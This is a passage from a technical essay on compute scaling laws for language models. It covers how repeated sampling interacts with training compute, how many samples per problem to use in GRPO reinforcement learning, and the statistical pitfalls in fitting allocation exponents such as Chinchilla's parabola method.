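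where C is training compute and all three constants may change with k. If samples only added a separate term, E would fall as k grew while K and α stayed the same.

On GSM8K, all three changed. The floor E fell from about 2 at one sample to almost zero at 100. A floor of 2 means single attempts would never succeed more than 14 per cent of the time, however much compute went into training. The exponent α rose from 0.121 at one sample to 0.375 at 10,000, so ten times the training compute cuts the part of the error above the floor by 24 per cent with one attempt and by 58 per cent with 10,000. On MATH, the exponent reached 0.58. Splitting compute into N and D gave similar results, with every term depending on k.

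These fits come from a single family of models and use the negative logarithm of average pass@k, whereas Roberts and colleagues use the average itself. Even so, the fits make it unlikely that one sampling term will work for all models. They also give reason for caution about long extrapolations, because Schaeffer and colleagues could reliably predict the largest Pythia model's results only with checkpoints within a factor of about 100 of its compute, or about 30 when k was 10,000. Their data do support one shortcut that Roberts and colleagues use. A model's probability for a reference solution predicted pass@k about as well as training compute did, though slightly less well at large k.

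Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated the penalty for choosing the wrong model size at a fixed k. If r is the actual size divided by the best size, α is the exponent for size and β the one for data, the error above the floor is multiplied by

(β·r^(−α) + α·r^β)/(α + β)

This equals 1 at r = 1 and rises on both sides. If the exponents for size and data are equal, each is twice the compute exponent. Training a model ten times too small then gives the same result as training a well-proportioned model with 29 per cent of the compute when k = 1, and with only 6 per cent when k = 10,000. So overtraining wastes more compute as k grows, if k is the same for all models. Roberts and colleagues instead let the smaller model make ten times as many attempts, which may or may not make up for the loss.

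*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* uses a theoretical model to suggest why training and sampling interact. A linear model learns from n noisy examples, and some cases are much noisier than others. Its failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−h), where h is the smaller of two numbers. The first is inversely proportional to the model's remaining error, so it rises with training. The second depends only on how common the noisiest cases are. As n grows, h therefore rises and then levels off.

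While h is still rising, more training both lowers the error directly and raises h, and the benefit of raising h grows with the logarithm of k. If more training raises h from 0.30 to 0.31, failures fall by 2 per cent at ten attempts and by 9 per cent at 10,000. The rule is therefore to favour training until h levels off and then put further compute into attempts. The exponent h followed this pattern in a test on images that people had labelled inconsistently, and in a small language model trained on up to 6,309 worked GSM8K solutions. But the theory keeps model size fixed, so it supports more training data but doesn't determine whether the model should be smaller. For the Pythia models on MATH, h rose with size, which favours larger models.

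The form of this interaction decides whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters keeps growing. Suppose that samples shrink the whole error by a factor instead of removing a separate part of it:

−ln(pass@k) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)/k^h

Substituting for D and k as before gives the condition

(α − h)·A/N^α = (β + h)·B/D^β

The best model is again smaller than Chinchilla's, but the condition for the optimum still balances one power of N against one power of D. The allocation exponents are therefore the same as without sampling, and the model is smaller by a constant factor at every budget. That factor is about one half if α = β = 0.75, as the GSM8K exponent at 10,000 samples implies, and h = 0.37, as for the largest Pythia model on MATH. The best ratio of tokens to parameters would then be about four times its value without sampling at every budget, whereas under the additive law the ratio rises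 without limit.

If h is larger than α, the condition has no solution, and a smaller model is always better wherever the formula holds. The one-sample exponent on GSM8K implies an α of about 0.24, which would be smaller than h. Modest changes in the exponents can therefore shift the optimum from mild overtraining to the most extreme kind. No one has yet fitted laws with and without this interaction to the same overtrained models.

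## Sampling during reinforcement learning, where the best number of samples stops growing

Unlike a finished model, a model in reinforcement learning learns from its samples, so the number of samples per problem becomes a setting of the training run. Researchers have used a procedure much like Approach 1 of the Chinchilla study to look for the best number at each compute budget. They found that the best number rises with the budget over a wide range, as a power law would predict, and then levels off.

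### How a model learns from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning for reasoning starts from a pretrained model. At each update step, the model makes n attempts at each problem in a batch, and a program scores each attempt 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the average score for the problem from each attempt's score, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores for that problem. If one of four attempts succeeds, the average is 0.25, so before the division the success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every difference is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem in that step.

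A problem that the model solves with probability p therefore gives a learning signal with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.02, this is 15 per cent with eight attempts and 92 per cent with 128.

Sampling usually takes most of the hardware time, because the model has to write each attempt one token at a time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, assigned 64 of their 80 chips to writing attempts and 16 to updating the model. Updating takes more FLOP per token, however: about 6N to train on a token, compared with 2N to write it. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, counted FLOP for runs with two attempts per problem. Updates took about 72 per cent of the total in the best runs with simple rule-based scoring, and about 44 per cent when a 7-billion-parameter reward model did the scoring.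 When the model trains on everything it writes, the compute for sampling and for updating both grow roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the number of attempts can serve as a rough unit of compute.

### The IsoCompute study

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how to divide a budget of C attempts when

C = B_p·n·M

Here B_p is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of attempts per problem, and M is the number of update steps. The experiments used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Most trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and smaller ones trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

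The main experiments used mathematics problems sorted by how often the untrained Qwen2.5 model solved them in 16 attempts. The easy set had 6,000 problems with success rates of 30 to 60 per cent. The hard set had 5,000 problems that the model solved at most once. Each set also had 300 separate validation problems for measuring progress, with four attempts at each.

With 32 problems per batch, a million attempts are enough for about 3,900 update steps at n = 8, but only 61 at n = 512 and 15 at n = 2,048. A larger n gives the model more information about each problem per step but allows fewer steps.

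Such a comparison is fair only if training stays stable at every setting. Cheng and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate with the square root of the number of attempts per step, which worked better than keeping it constant or raising it proportionally. On the easy set, they added terms that keep the model's output varied and close to that of the original model. They left these terms out on the hard set, where the terms made training unstable. The two sets therefore differ in training method as well as difficulty, although they report that the main trend on the easy set was the same without the terms.

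### From training curves to the best n

The procedure follows Approach 1 closely up to the last step.

| Step | Approach 1, for training | IsoCompute study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vary one choice | Train several model sizes, each with four schedule lengths | Train with several values of n, keeping B_p fixed |
| 2. Clean the curves | Smooth the loss and interpolate | Keep only record-breaking points |
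| 3. Describe each curve | Use no formula | For each n, fit a sigmoid to success rate against compute |
| 4. Find the best performance at each budget | Take the lowest loss among all runs | Take the upper envelope of the fitted curves |
| 5. Read off the best choice | The N of the best run | The n of the highest curve |
| 6. Relate it to the budget | Fit a straight line to log N against log C | Fit a sigmoid to log n against log C |

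A record-breaking point is one where the validation success rate enters a higher bin than at any smaller amount of compute. If successive checkpoints score 40, 43, 42, 45 and 44 per cent, the procedure keeps those with 40, 43 and 45. The other two cannot be the best use of their compute, because stopping earlier would have given a better model. Dropping them also keeps long runs, whose checkpoints resemble one another, from dominating the fit.

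However, some records are probably due to luck. With four attempts at each of 300 problems, the sampling error can be more than one percentage point, while the bins can be as narrow as half a point. Keeping only the highest scores favors scores with positive errors. The fitted curve smooths out some of this noise but keeps the upward bias.

The sigmoid in step 3 is an S-shaped curve. Khatri and colleagues write it as

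R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^q)

where R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and q sets the steepness. Curves for small n rise early and level off early. Those for large n rise later but keep improving for longer, so they overtake the others as the budget grows.

The extra schedule lengths of Approach 1 may be unnecessary here. Cheng and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after ten warm-up steps in their preliminary tests. If they did the same in the main runs, a run stopped at step 100 is as good as one planned for 100 steps, so each run gives a fair result for every M.

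### Where the best n levels off

With 32 problems per batch, the best n on the easy set rose to 512 and stayed there. Larger values of n, up to 2,048, did not beat it at any budget tested. On the hard set, the best n levelled off at 128, and runs with 512 ended with a lower success rate. The pattern was similar when B_p and M could vary too.

On the easy set, changing the number of problems per batch (B_p) moved the validation result by 1.9 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent for changing n. The two effects were closer on the hard set (2.2 and 3.1 per cent), which makes the best n less certain there. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing n from the fitted curve, then the smallest B_p that keeps training stable, and using the remaining compute for update steps (M). With B_p fixed, the exponents for n and M must add up to 1. Once n stops growing, its exponent is 0 and that of M is 1, so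 all further compute goes into longer training.

Part of the levelling-off comes from the limits of the experiment. Hardware restricted B_p times n to 65,536 on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard set. With 1,024 problems per batch, n could not exceed 16 on the hard set, so a plateau at 16 there is not evidence that the best n stops growing. With 32 problems per batch, the limits were 2,048 and 512, well above the two plateaus. But n = 2,048 allowed so few steps at the tested budgets that it might still become the best choice at larger ones.

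A better reason to expect a lasting plateau is that a model can learn only so much from a fixed set of problems. When Cheng and colleagues cut the easy set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best n stopped growing at 256, and runs with n = 512 overfitted and did worse. A run of C attempts goes through a set of D problems C/(nD) times. At n = 256, a million attempts cover two thirds of the larger set but go through the smaller one almost eight times. With that much repetition, validation performance starts to fall before a run with larger n, which improves more slowly, can catch up.

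The plateau also depends on the model. On easy sets chosen for each model in the same way, the best n was 64 for Qwen3-4B and only 16 for Llama-3.1-8B. At n = 128, validation success for both stopped rising or fell while success on the training problems kept improving. A Qwen model similar in size to Llama-3.1-8B did best at n = 512, so its result would not have predicted the best n for Llama.

### Different benefits on easy and hard problems

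Cheng and colleagues used two more measures to see what the extra attempts improve. Best@4 is the same as pass@4. Worst@4 is the share of problems on which all four attempts are correct, so it measures reliability.

On the easy set, worst@4 needed a larger n than best@4, because the model could already find correct solutions and extra attempts mostly made it more consistent. On the hard set, best@4 needed the larger n, because more attempts helped the model discover rare correct solutions. On an even harder set, which the original model had failed in 128 attempts per problem, larger n kept improving best@4, but worst@4 was highest at n = 64. The best n for the average success rate is a compromise between the best values for these two metrics.

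Hard problems have a lower plateau, even though they need more attempts to produce any signal, because smaller groups let the model try more problems on the same budget. Suppose every problem has p = 0.02 and the budget is 1,024 attempts. With n = 8, the model tries 128 problems and about 19 of them give a signal. With n = 128, it tries eight and about seven give a signal. The larger groups waste fewer problems but produce less than half as many useful comparisons. A larger n also wastes more attempts on each problem the model cannot solve at all.

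For a single problem, theory favours more update steps over more attempts. Averaging over n attempts makes an update less noisy but does not change its expected direction. In the simple model that Cheng and colleagues use, the remaining shortfall after M steps is bounded by a quantity proportional to

A/(nM) + B/M

where A is much larger than B. With nM fixed, the first term is constant, and the second is smallest when M is as large as possible.

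Cheng and colleagues attribute the opposite result in practice to interference, where an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. They compared two runs on the easy set after the same number of attempts. With n = 8, success rates moved towards the extremes, and some problems ended near zero although all had started between 30 and 60 per cent. With n = 128, progress was more even. But the n = 8 run went through the problems 16 times and the n = 128 run only once, so repetition could also explain the difference.

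A larger n also gives GRPO a more accurate average score to compare attempts with. To isolate this effect, they generated 256 attempts per problem, averaged all their scores, and updated the model on a random 64. This did little or no better than an ordinary run with 64 attempts, while updating on all 256 did best. They conclude that the main benefit of a larger n is the wider range of attempts the model learns from, though using all 256 also makes each update less noisy.

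### Sigmoid, power law or constant

Another line of theory predicts that the best n does not grow at all. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, showed that the error in a GRPO update has the form

c₁/B_p + c₂/(B_p·n) + c₃/(B_p·n²)

The first term comes from using only some of the problems, the second from the randomness of the attempts, and the third mainly from estimating the average score from only n attempts. If each step has K attempts in total, then B_p = K/n and the error becomes

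(c₁n + c₂ + c₃/n)/K

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives n = √(c₃/c₁). K has dropped out, so the allocation exponent is zero.

The result minimises an upper bound on the model's shortfall, and the n that minimises the bound may not minimise the shortfall itself. It also favours a large n only to the extent that a better estimate of the average helps, and Cheng and colleagues found that it helped little. A later paper, *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that the best n can vary between datasets and during training, and re-estimates c₃/c₁ from pilot samples as training proceeds. If the ratio rises during training, longer runs would favour a larger n, which could explain some of the growth in the IsoCompute results.

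One experiment does support a small n. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared five and 64 attempts per problem on GSM8K. Both reached similar peak performance, but five attempts used much less compute. If the peaks really are equal, a large n has a slower start and no later advantage.

Cheng and colleagues describe the relation between the best n and the budget as roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes over a substantial range. Someone who had measured only that range would have reported a power law. A made-up example shows how badly this could go wrong. Let c be the budget divided by some reference budget, and let the best n be

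n = 8 × 64^(c/(1+c))

On logarithmic axes, this is a sigmoid rising from 8 to 512. A power law fitted between c = 0.32 and c = 3.2 has an exponent of 0.94.

| Budget c | True best n | Power-law prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 3.2 | 188 | 188 |
| 10 | 351 | 555 |
| 100 | 491 | 4,800 |
| 1,000 | 510 | 42,000 |

Within the fitted range, the two curves differ by at most 5 per cent, which is too little to detect in an experiment that tries only powers of two, as the IsoCompute study did. At 100 times the reference budget, however, the power law gives about ten times too many attempts per problem and therefore, with B_p fixed, a tenth of the right number of update steps.

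Cheng and colleagues do not report a statistical comparison between their sigmoid and a power law. The main evidence against a power law is that runs with n above the plateau did not improve the results. Researchers should similarly test values well beyond the best one found so far, at the largest budget available, before extrapolating any fitted optimum.

The same problem arises with performance curves. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours, and its success rate levelled off near 65 per cent. A power law of the form A − D/C^q, fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, predicted a ceiling of 100 per cent. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the prediction to 74 per cent. The sigmoid predicted 64.5 per cent in both cases. When C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid approaches the same power law, so its advantage came from fitting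 the earlier part of training better.

A sigmoid does not always extrapolate better than a straight line in log C. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs. Both fits explained more than 99 per cent of the variation on average. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

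### After training has ended

The plateau in n during training does not limit how many samples are useful at inference. Extra samples from a finished model cannot cause interference or overfitting, and they do not take compute away from update steps. During reinforcement learning, the distribution of p across problems keeps changing as the model trains on its samples, so the formulas for pass@k cannot predict the best n.

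The form of the curve also needs testing at inference, because success rates there can level off for other reasons, such as the limits of voting or a verifier's mistakes. Singhi and colleagues fitted their power laws for S with at most 128 solutions per problem, so their data cannot show whether the best S continues to grow beyond that. The choice of measure also matters in both settings, since the best number of attempts for coverage may not be best for reliability.

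Reinforcement learning also changes how much a model gains from later sampling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved. Pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 per cent. On AIME 2024, the same training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1,024. A coverage curve measured before reinforcement learning can therefore be too low or too high for the trained model.

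## How errors enter the optima and the exponents

To get an allocation exponent, researchers smooth the measured curves, find the best choice at each budget, fit a straight line through those choices on logarithmic axes, and extend the line to larger budgets. The straight line assumes a power law, which may be the wrong shape, as it was for the number of attempts in reinforcement learning. Even when a power law is correct, errors in smoothing the curves or finding the best choices can shift the fitted line.

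The harm depends on whether the error changes with the budget. If every estimated optimum is 20 per cent too high, the fitted line shifts up but keeps its slope, and a forecast for any budget is 20 per cent too high. If the error instead grows from zero at the bottom of a 100-fold range of budgets to 20 per cent at the top, the exponent is too high by 0.04, and a forecast for a budget 1,000 times larger than the top one is 58 per cent too high. Schaeffer and colleagues introduced an error that changes with model size by stretching Chinchilla's parameter counts by a factor s on a logarithmic axis, which divided α by almost exactly s.

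### Smooth curves can still be wrong

Smoothing removes visible jitter, but it doesn't remove errors that neighbouring points share. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error in a test score: prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise, which arises because the test contains only some of the possible questions. Their variances add up to the total variance.

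A curve measured on the same questions at every point shows only the prediction noise. Wang makes this point about scores tracked during training, but it also applies to success rate plotted against S or V. Even if one curve lies clearly above another over its whole length, a different, equally good set of questions might reverse their order.

Interpolation also makes the data look more plentiful than they are. Eight values of S give eight curves, so the best S can take only eight values, however many budgets the researchers read off the curves. An interval for the exponent that treated each budget as a separate measurement would be far too narrow.

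### Why a parabola misses the minimum

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that Approach 2's parabola fits can miss the best model size even with noise-free data. They used the Chinchilla formula to calculate losses for 15 model sizes at each of five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP. When α and β were both 0.31 and each set of sizes was centred on the true optimum, the fits recovered that optimum. With Hoffmann's published values of 0.34 and 0.28, the exponent was still right but the intercept of the fitted line was wrong.

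A short expansion shows why. Let w = ln(N/N_opt), the distance from the best size on a logarithmic axis. At a fixed budget, the loss above the floor is proportional to

β·e^(−αw) + α·e^(βw)

For small w, this is approximately

(α + β)·[1 + αβw²/2 + αβ(β − α)w³/6]

The squared term is a parabola with its lowest point in the right place. The cubed term makes one side of the valley steeper than the other, and it disappears only if α equals β. Otherwise the fitted parabola shifts sideways to follow it. For 15 evenly spaced sizes from N_opt/K to K·N_opt, the shift in ln N works out at about

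0.114·(α − β)·(ln K)²

This expression does not depend on the budget, so the fitted optimum is off by the same factor at every budget. This error shifts the line but does not change the exponent. The shift grows with the difference between α and β and with the square of the grid's width on a logarithmic axis.

The simulations by Czech and colleagues agree closely. With the Chinchilla values, the predicted number of training tokens at 10²⁴ FLOP was 0.3 per cent too low for a grid from half to twice the optimum, and 5.1 per cent too low for one from a sixteenth to 16 times. With more unequal exponents, where α was three times β, the errors were 1.7 and 23 per cent. Few published estimates for text have exponents that unequal, but some for images, audio and proteins come closer.

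A second error arises because researchers have to choose the grid before they know the optimum. If every grid is centred on three times the best number of tokens, the fitted minimum moves towards the middle of the grid, by about 4 per cent for a very narrow grid with α = β = 0.31. A wider grid reduces this error because it includes more of the curve around the true minimum, so narrowing the grid to avoid the first error makes the second one worse.

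Again, an offset that is the same at every budget does not change the exponent. But if the grid is centred correctly at the smallest budget and drifts to three times the optimum at the largest, the exponent changes too, and the error grows with extrapolation. The two errors can reinforce or partly cancel each other. In the lopsided case with a drifting grid, the predicted number of tokens was up to 35 per cent off at 10²⁴ FLOP. Czech and colleagues found signs of off-centre and drifting grids in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

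### What the error may have cost Llama 3

To estimate the practical effect of these errors, Czech and colleagues recovered the Llama 3 data points from a published chart and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the training budget of the 405-billion-parameter model. Their parabola fit gave an exponent of 0.537 for data, the same as Meta's. Compared with a fit of the full loss formula, it gave about 60 per cent too many tokens and therefore too small a model. A better split between model size and tokens could have reached the same loss with 6.5 per cent less compute.

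They value this waste at $1.4 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million, assuming that H100 chips cost $2 an hour and run at half their peak speed. The total implies a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, double the chip's usual rating for 16-bit training. At the usual rating, the waste would be closer to $2.8 million.

The parabola's shape explains little of the gap. When Czech and colleagues simulated Llama 3 with a narrow, drifting grid, the waste was only 0.2 per cent, because α and β are nearly equal. Most of the 6.5 per cent disappeared when they removed points far to one side of a minimum and budgets whose curves were too flat to show a clear minimum. So the main problem seems to be where Meta placed its training runs. The 6.5 per cent figure also assumes the full formula is correct, although nobody has trained the model it recommends at that budget.

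### Fitting the whole formula more reliably

The proposed remedy is to return to Approach 3 and fit all five constants of the loss formula with a safer search. If α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds their best values directly. The program therefore searches only over α and β. It tries a grid of 32 values for each, solves for the other three constants at every pair, and refines the best pair. Czech and colleagues call this variable projection. It removes the search directions in which the error barely changes, which can make an optimiser stop too early, as happened in the original Chinchilla fit.

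They compared the methods on 9,216 noisy artificial datasets based on the lopsided formula and a drifting grid. The true exponent for model size was 0.25. The largest error was 34 per cent of that value with variable projection, 44 per cent with the original Approach 3 set-up, and 716 per cent with parabolas. Approach 3 with a single random starting point was also unreliable, with errors of up to 296 per cent. The noise in this test was mostly stronger than in real training runs, so the extreme errors show rare failures rather than typical results. With realistic noise, equal α and β, and perfectly centred grids, the parabola method's estimates still had about eight times the variance of the others.

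All these artificial data came from the Chinchilla formula, so they favour methods that fit it. If size and data interact, as Videau and colleagues found, the full fit can also give the wrong answer. As a middle course, *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits a nonlinear curve to each of 18 isoFLOP profiles and requires each minimum to lie within a factor of five of the model sizes in the data. All 18 passed, but the requirement is loose, since it can accept a minimum well outside the tested range. The exponents were 0.52 for size and 0.48 for data.

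The remedy is not yet available for inference, because nobody has derived a formula for best-of-N's success rate as a function of S and V. Researchers still have to locate each peak directly, so grid placement matters even more.

### How fitting choices change the answer

Researchers can get different exponents from the same training runs. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and tried many ways of refitting three sets of runs: the recovered Chinchilla data, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and their own runs, with models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

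The range of the data had one of the clearest effects. Fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a best ratio below 18 for budgets above 10²² FLOP, while fitting only runs with at least 22 gave one above 22. Both subsets exclude the familiar ratio of 20. Removing models with more than about 100 million parameters also shifted the result substantially. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, likewise note that very large models lead to a different law from small ones, and they fix the range of budgets before fitting.

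Other choices mattered less predictably:

- **Learning rate.** Using one learning rate for every model size, instead of the best one for each size, changed the fitted law dramatically.
- **Checkpoints.** Including measurements from the middle of training sometimes made the fits more stable, but not reliably.
- **Starting values.** On the Chinchilla data, a search that began from Hoffmann's published constants ended close to them, although a broader search found a better fit.
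- **Measure of error.** Changing how the fit penalises errors had a smaller effect, but the recommended amounts of data still covered a wide range.
- **Optimiser.** Many optimisers reached similar solutions, and the exceptions followed no clear pattern.

Readers often cannot tell which choices researchers made in a study. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 give a numerical scaling law, but only 28 describe how they fitted their curves, 19 provide analysis code, and 17 share scores or checkpoints. Most do not meaningfully test their law. The survey also found no agreement on how far beyond the data a law stays accurate.

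### The limits of the grid for solutions and verifications

The fit by Singhi and colleagues has a similar problem with range. For the two smaller models, S and V each run from 1 to 128, and λ is 2, so C = S(1 + 2V). The paper does not discuss how this grid restricts the exponents, but the limits on V keep S between C/257 (at V = 128) and C/3 (at V = 1).

| Budget C | Smallest S available | Largest S available |
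|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 1 | 8 |
| 256 | 1 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 128 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 128 |
| 16,384 | 64 | 128 |
| 32,896 | 128 | 128 |

At a budget of 16,384, the only choices are 64 and 128 solutions for every model and verifier, so the experiment could not show whether 20 solutions with 400 verifications each would work better.

The two corners of the grid already imply a slope. S rises from 1 to 128 while the budget rises from 3 to 32,896, so a line between the corners has an exponent of

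ln 128 / ln(32,896/3) = 0.52

The same holds for V. For the 70-billion-parameter model, with λ = 1 and a limit of 64, the slope is 0.54. Even if the success rates contained no information and S were chosen at random on a logarithmic scale from the values allowed at each budget, the expected exponent for S over the whole range of the larger grid would be about 0.53. A result near one half is therefore weak evidence about inference unless the fitted budgets allow other results.

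How much the slope can vary depends on the budgets in the fit. The next table gives the slopes a straight line can have while staying inside the larger grid.

| Budgets in the fit | Possible exponents for S |
|---|---|
| 3 to 32,896 | 0.52 only |
| 10 to 10,000 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
| 30 to 3,000 | 0.03 to 1.05 |

The grid has little effect on a fit to the middle of the range but a large effect on one that includes both ends. The reported exponents give some indication of which budgets can have affected the fits. With Qwen's exponent of 0.75, S would grow 178-fold over a 1,000-fold range of budgets, which is more than the grid allows. That power law can therefore hold over at most a 650-fold range of budgets, although the grid covers an 11,000-fold range. The Llama 8B exponent of 0.57 could hold over a range of about 5,000-fold, so the grid may have influenced it more.

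The grid does not explain the main finding that solutions should grow faster than verifications. It would pull both exponents towards the same value, but the exponent for S is larger with all three models. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would provide, because all three fits use 128 MATH problems, apparently the same ones.

The spacing between settings adds another error. S and V are powers of two, so the nearest available value can differ from the true optimum by a factor of up to 1.4. If the values at the two ends of a 100-fold range are off by that much in opposite directions, the exponent is off by 0.15, and over a 1,000-fold range it is off by 0.10. The exponents for S differ by 0.18 between the models, so much of that difference could come from the spacing.

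### Noise from 128 problems

For a model that solves 70 per cent of 128 problems, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/128), or about 4 points. Locating the best S depends on much smaller differences, but those differences are also more precise than the individual scores, because every setting faces the same problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing scores problem by problem for this reason. If two settings have the same standard error s, and the correlation between their results on individual problems is ρ, the standard error of the difference is

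s·√(2(1 − ρ))

If each score has a standard error of s = 4 points, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points for unrelated results, 4 points for ρ = 0.5 and 1.3 points for ρ = 0.95. Across many tests and over 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the standard error of a difference is usually about as large as that of a single score, which corresponds to ρ = 0.5. Results from two settings of S and V for one model should be more strongly correlated, especially if the settings share many solutions.

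Averaging over repeated answers reduces the standard error further. For the difference between two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives typical standard errors of 6 points unpaired, 4 points paired, and 1 to 2 points paired and averaged. More answers per problem cannot reduce the part of the error that comes from the choice of problems.

An error of one point can change the apparent optimum. If one setting is truly half a point worse than another and the standard error of the difference is one point, the worse setting will score higher 31 per cent of the time. When several settings are close to the peak, noise will often determine which one scores highest.

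### Reusing one pool of samples

Singhi and colleagues estimated every setting from one pool of solutions and verifications, so the estimates share their errors. If the pool contains an unusually convincing wrong solution to some problem, that solution affects the results for many values of S at once, and the curves remain smooth.

For pass@k, Kazdan and colleagues proved that this dependence is so strong that a problem's estimate at any k determines its estimate at every other k, as long as the pool contains at least one success and one failure. Plotting more points on the curve therefore adds no information. They also proved that the estimates differ in precision. For a problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time, with 128 recorded samples, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points for pass@1 but 45 points for pass@128.

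Best-of-N has the same weakness at the top of the grid. With 128 recorded solutions per problem, the estimate for S = 1 averages 128 outcomes, but S = 128 allows only one group, so its estimate is a single success or failure. The settings at the largest budgets, which strongly influence the slope, are therefore among the noisiest. A pool several times larger than the largest S would reduce this noise, and a second, independent pool would show how much the exponents depend on chance.

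### A misplaced optimum may cost little

Performance often changes little near the optimum, because the penalty for a wrong choice grows roughly with the square of the distance from it. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, using 1.6 times the best number of tokens, with a correspondingly smaller model, wastes about 7.5 per cent of the compute, close to the 6.5 per cent that Czech and colleagues calculated for Llama 3. An error of a factor of two wastes 16 per cent, and a factor of four wastes 48 per cent.

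The division of compute can matter even less at inference, and it hardly affected performance in Iyengar's tests on MATH-500. Where the optimum is this flat, a user who stays within the tested budgets may lose little by following an inaccurate exponent. Flatness also helps explain why the exponents are hard to measure, since noise can easily change which of several nearly equal settings scores best. Where the division matters more, as on GPQA in the same tests, the peak is sharper and can be found with fewer test problems.

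This is less reassuring the further the line is extrapolated. Over a 1,000-fold increase in budget, exponents of 0.57 and 0.75 give numbers of solutions that differ by a factor of 3.5. A small loss in success rate can also mean a lot of wasted compute. Once the Llama 8B verifier had matched voting, each further doubling of compute added only about 1 per cent to the success rate. At that rate, a division of compute that loses half a per cent wastes about 30 per cent of the budget.

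### Checks for a sound study

Most of these errors leave traces that researchers can look for before they publish an exponent. A study of inference compute should report at least the following:

- **The grid and the fitted range.** The report should list every setting tested and the budgets used in the fit, ideally chosen in advance. It should also give the exponents that the grid would allow or produce by itself.
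- **Settings on both sides of each optimum.** If the best S is the smallest or largest available at some budget, the true optimum may lie outside the grid, and the fit should leave that budget out. For isoFLOP curves, Czech and colleagues also drop budgets with fewer than six points, or whose curvature is not clearly positive.
- **A test on artificial data.** Researchers can run the whole procedure on success rates generated from a known rule, and again on rates that favour no setting. The first test shows whether the method recovers the right exponent, and the second shows what it finds when there is nothing to find.
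- **Intervals that include every step.** These require drawing new sets of problems and samples from the data, with replacement, and repeating the smoothing, the search for optima and the fit each time. Resampling only the final points on the line misses most of the error.
- **Agreement between methods.** The exponents should not change much with a different smoothing method or when the smallest or largest budgets are left out. Separately fitted exponents for S and V should also add up to the budget.
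- **A prediction tested at a larger budget.** The study should run the recommended setting beyond the fitted range, together with settings that use half and twice as many solutions. Without those neighbours, a good score does not show that the division was right.
- **Results for individual problems.** With these and the analysis code, other researchers can make paired comparisons and repeat the fit, which for Chinchilla required recovering the data from a chart.

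## Forecasting with an exchange rate between training and inference compute

An allocation exponent helps someone who has a budget to divide. Forecasters usually have a different question: if a developer trains a model with a tenth of the compute, how much more inference compute per task would bring it back to the same score? The answer is the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. It is easiest to state in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Let ρ be the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that make up for losing one order of magnitude of training compute. If training compute falls by a factor of c, inference compute per task must then rise by a factor of

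c^ρ

For a tenfold cut in training, that means 10 times the inference compute if ρ = 1 and 100 times if ρ = 2.

### Reading the rate from curves of equal performance

To measure ρ, a researcher needs several models trained with different amounts of compute, and each model's score at several inference budgets. Plotting score against inference compute gives one curve per model, which shows how much inference compute that model needs to reach a chosen score. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reaches 60 per cent with 10¹⁵ FLOP per task, and one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs 3 × 10¹⁶. The second model has a tenth of the training compute and needs 30 times the inference compute, so ρ is log 30 / log 10, or about 1.5. Plotting these inference budgets against training compute on logarithmic axes gives a curve of equal performance, and ρ is its steepness.

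The shape of that curve depends on how training and sampling interact. If the whole error is proportional to 1/(C^a·k^h), the curve is a straight line and ρ, counted in samples, is a/h at every budget. In the Train-to-Test law by Roberts and colleagues, sampling can remove only the term of the loss that depends on the number of samples. Each further cut in training compute therefore takes more samples to offset than the last, until no number is enough. This makes the curve L-shaped, so a single value of ρ describes only the part where it was measured.

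### An early measurement on board games

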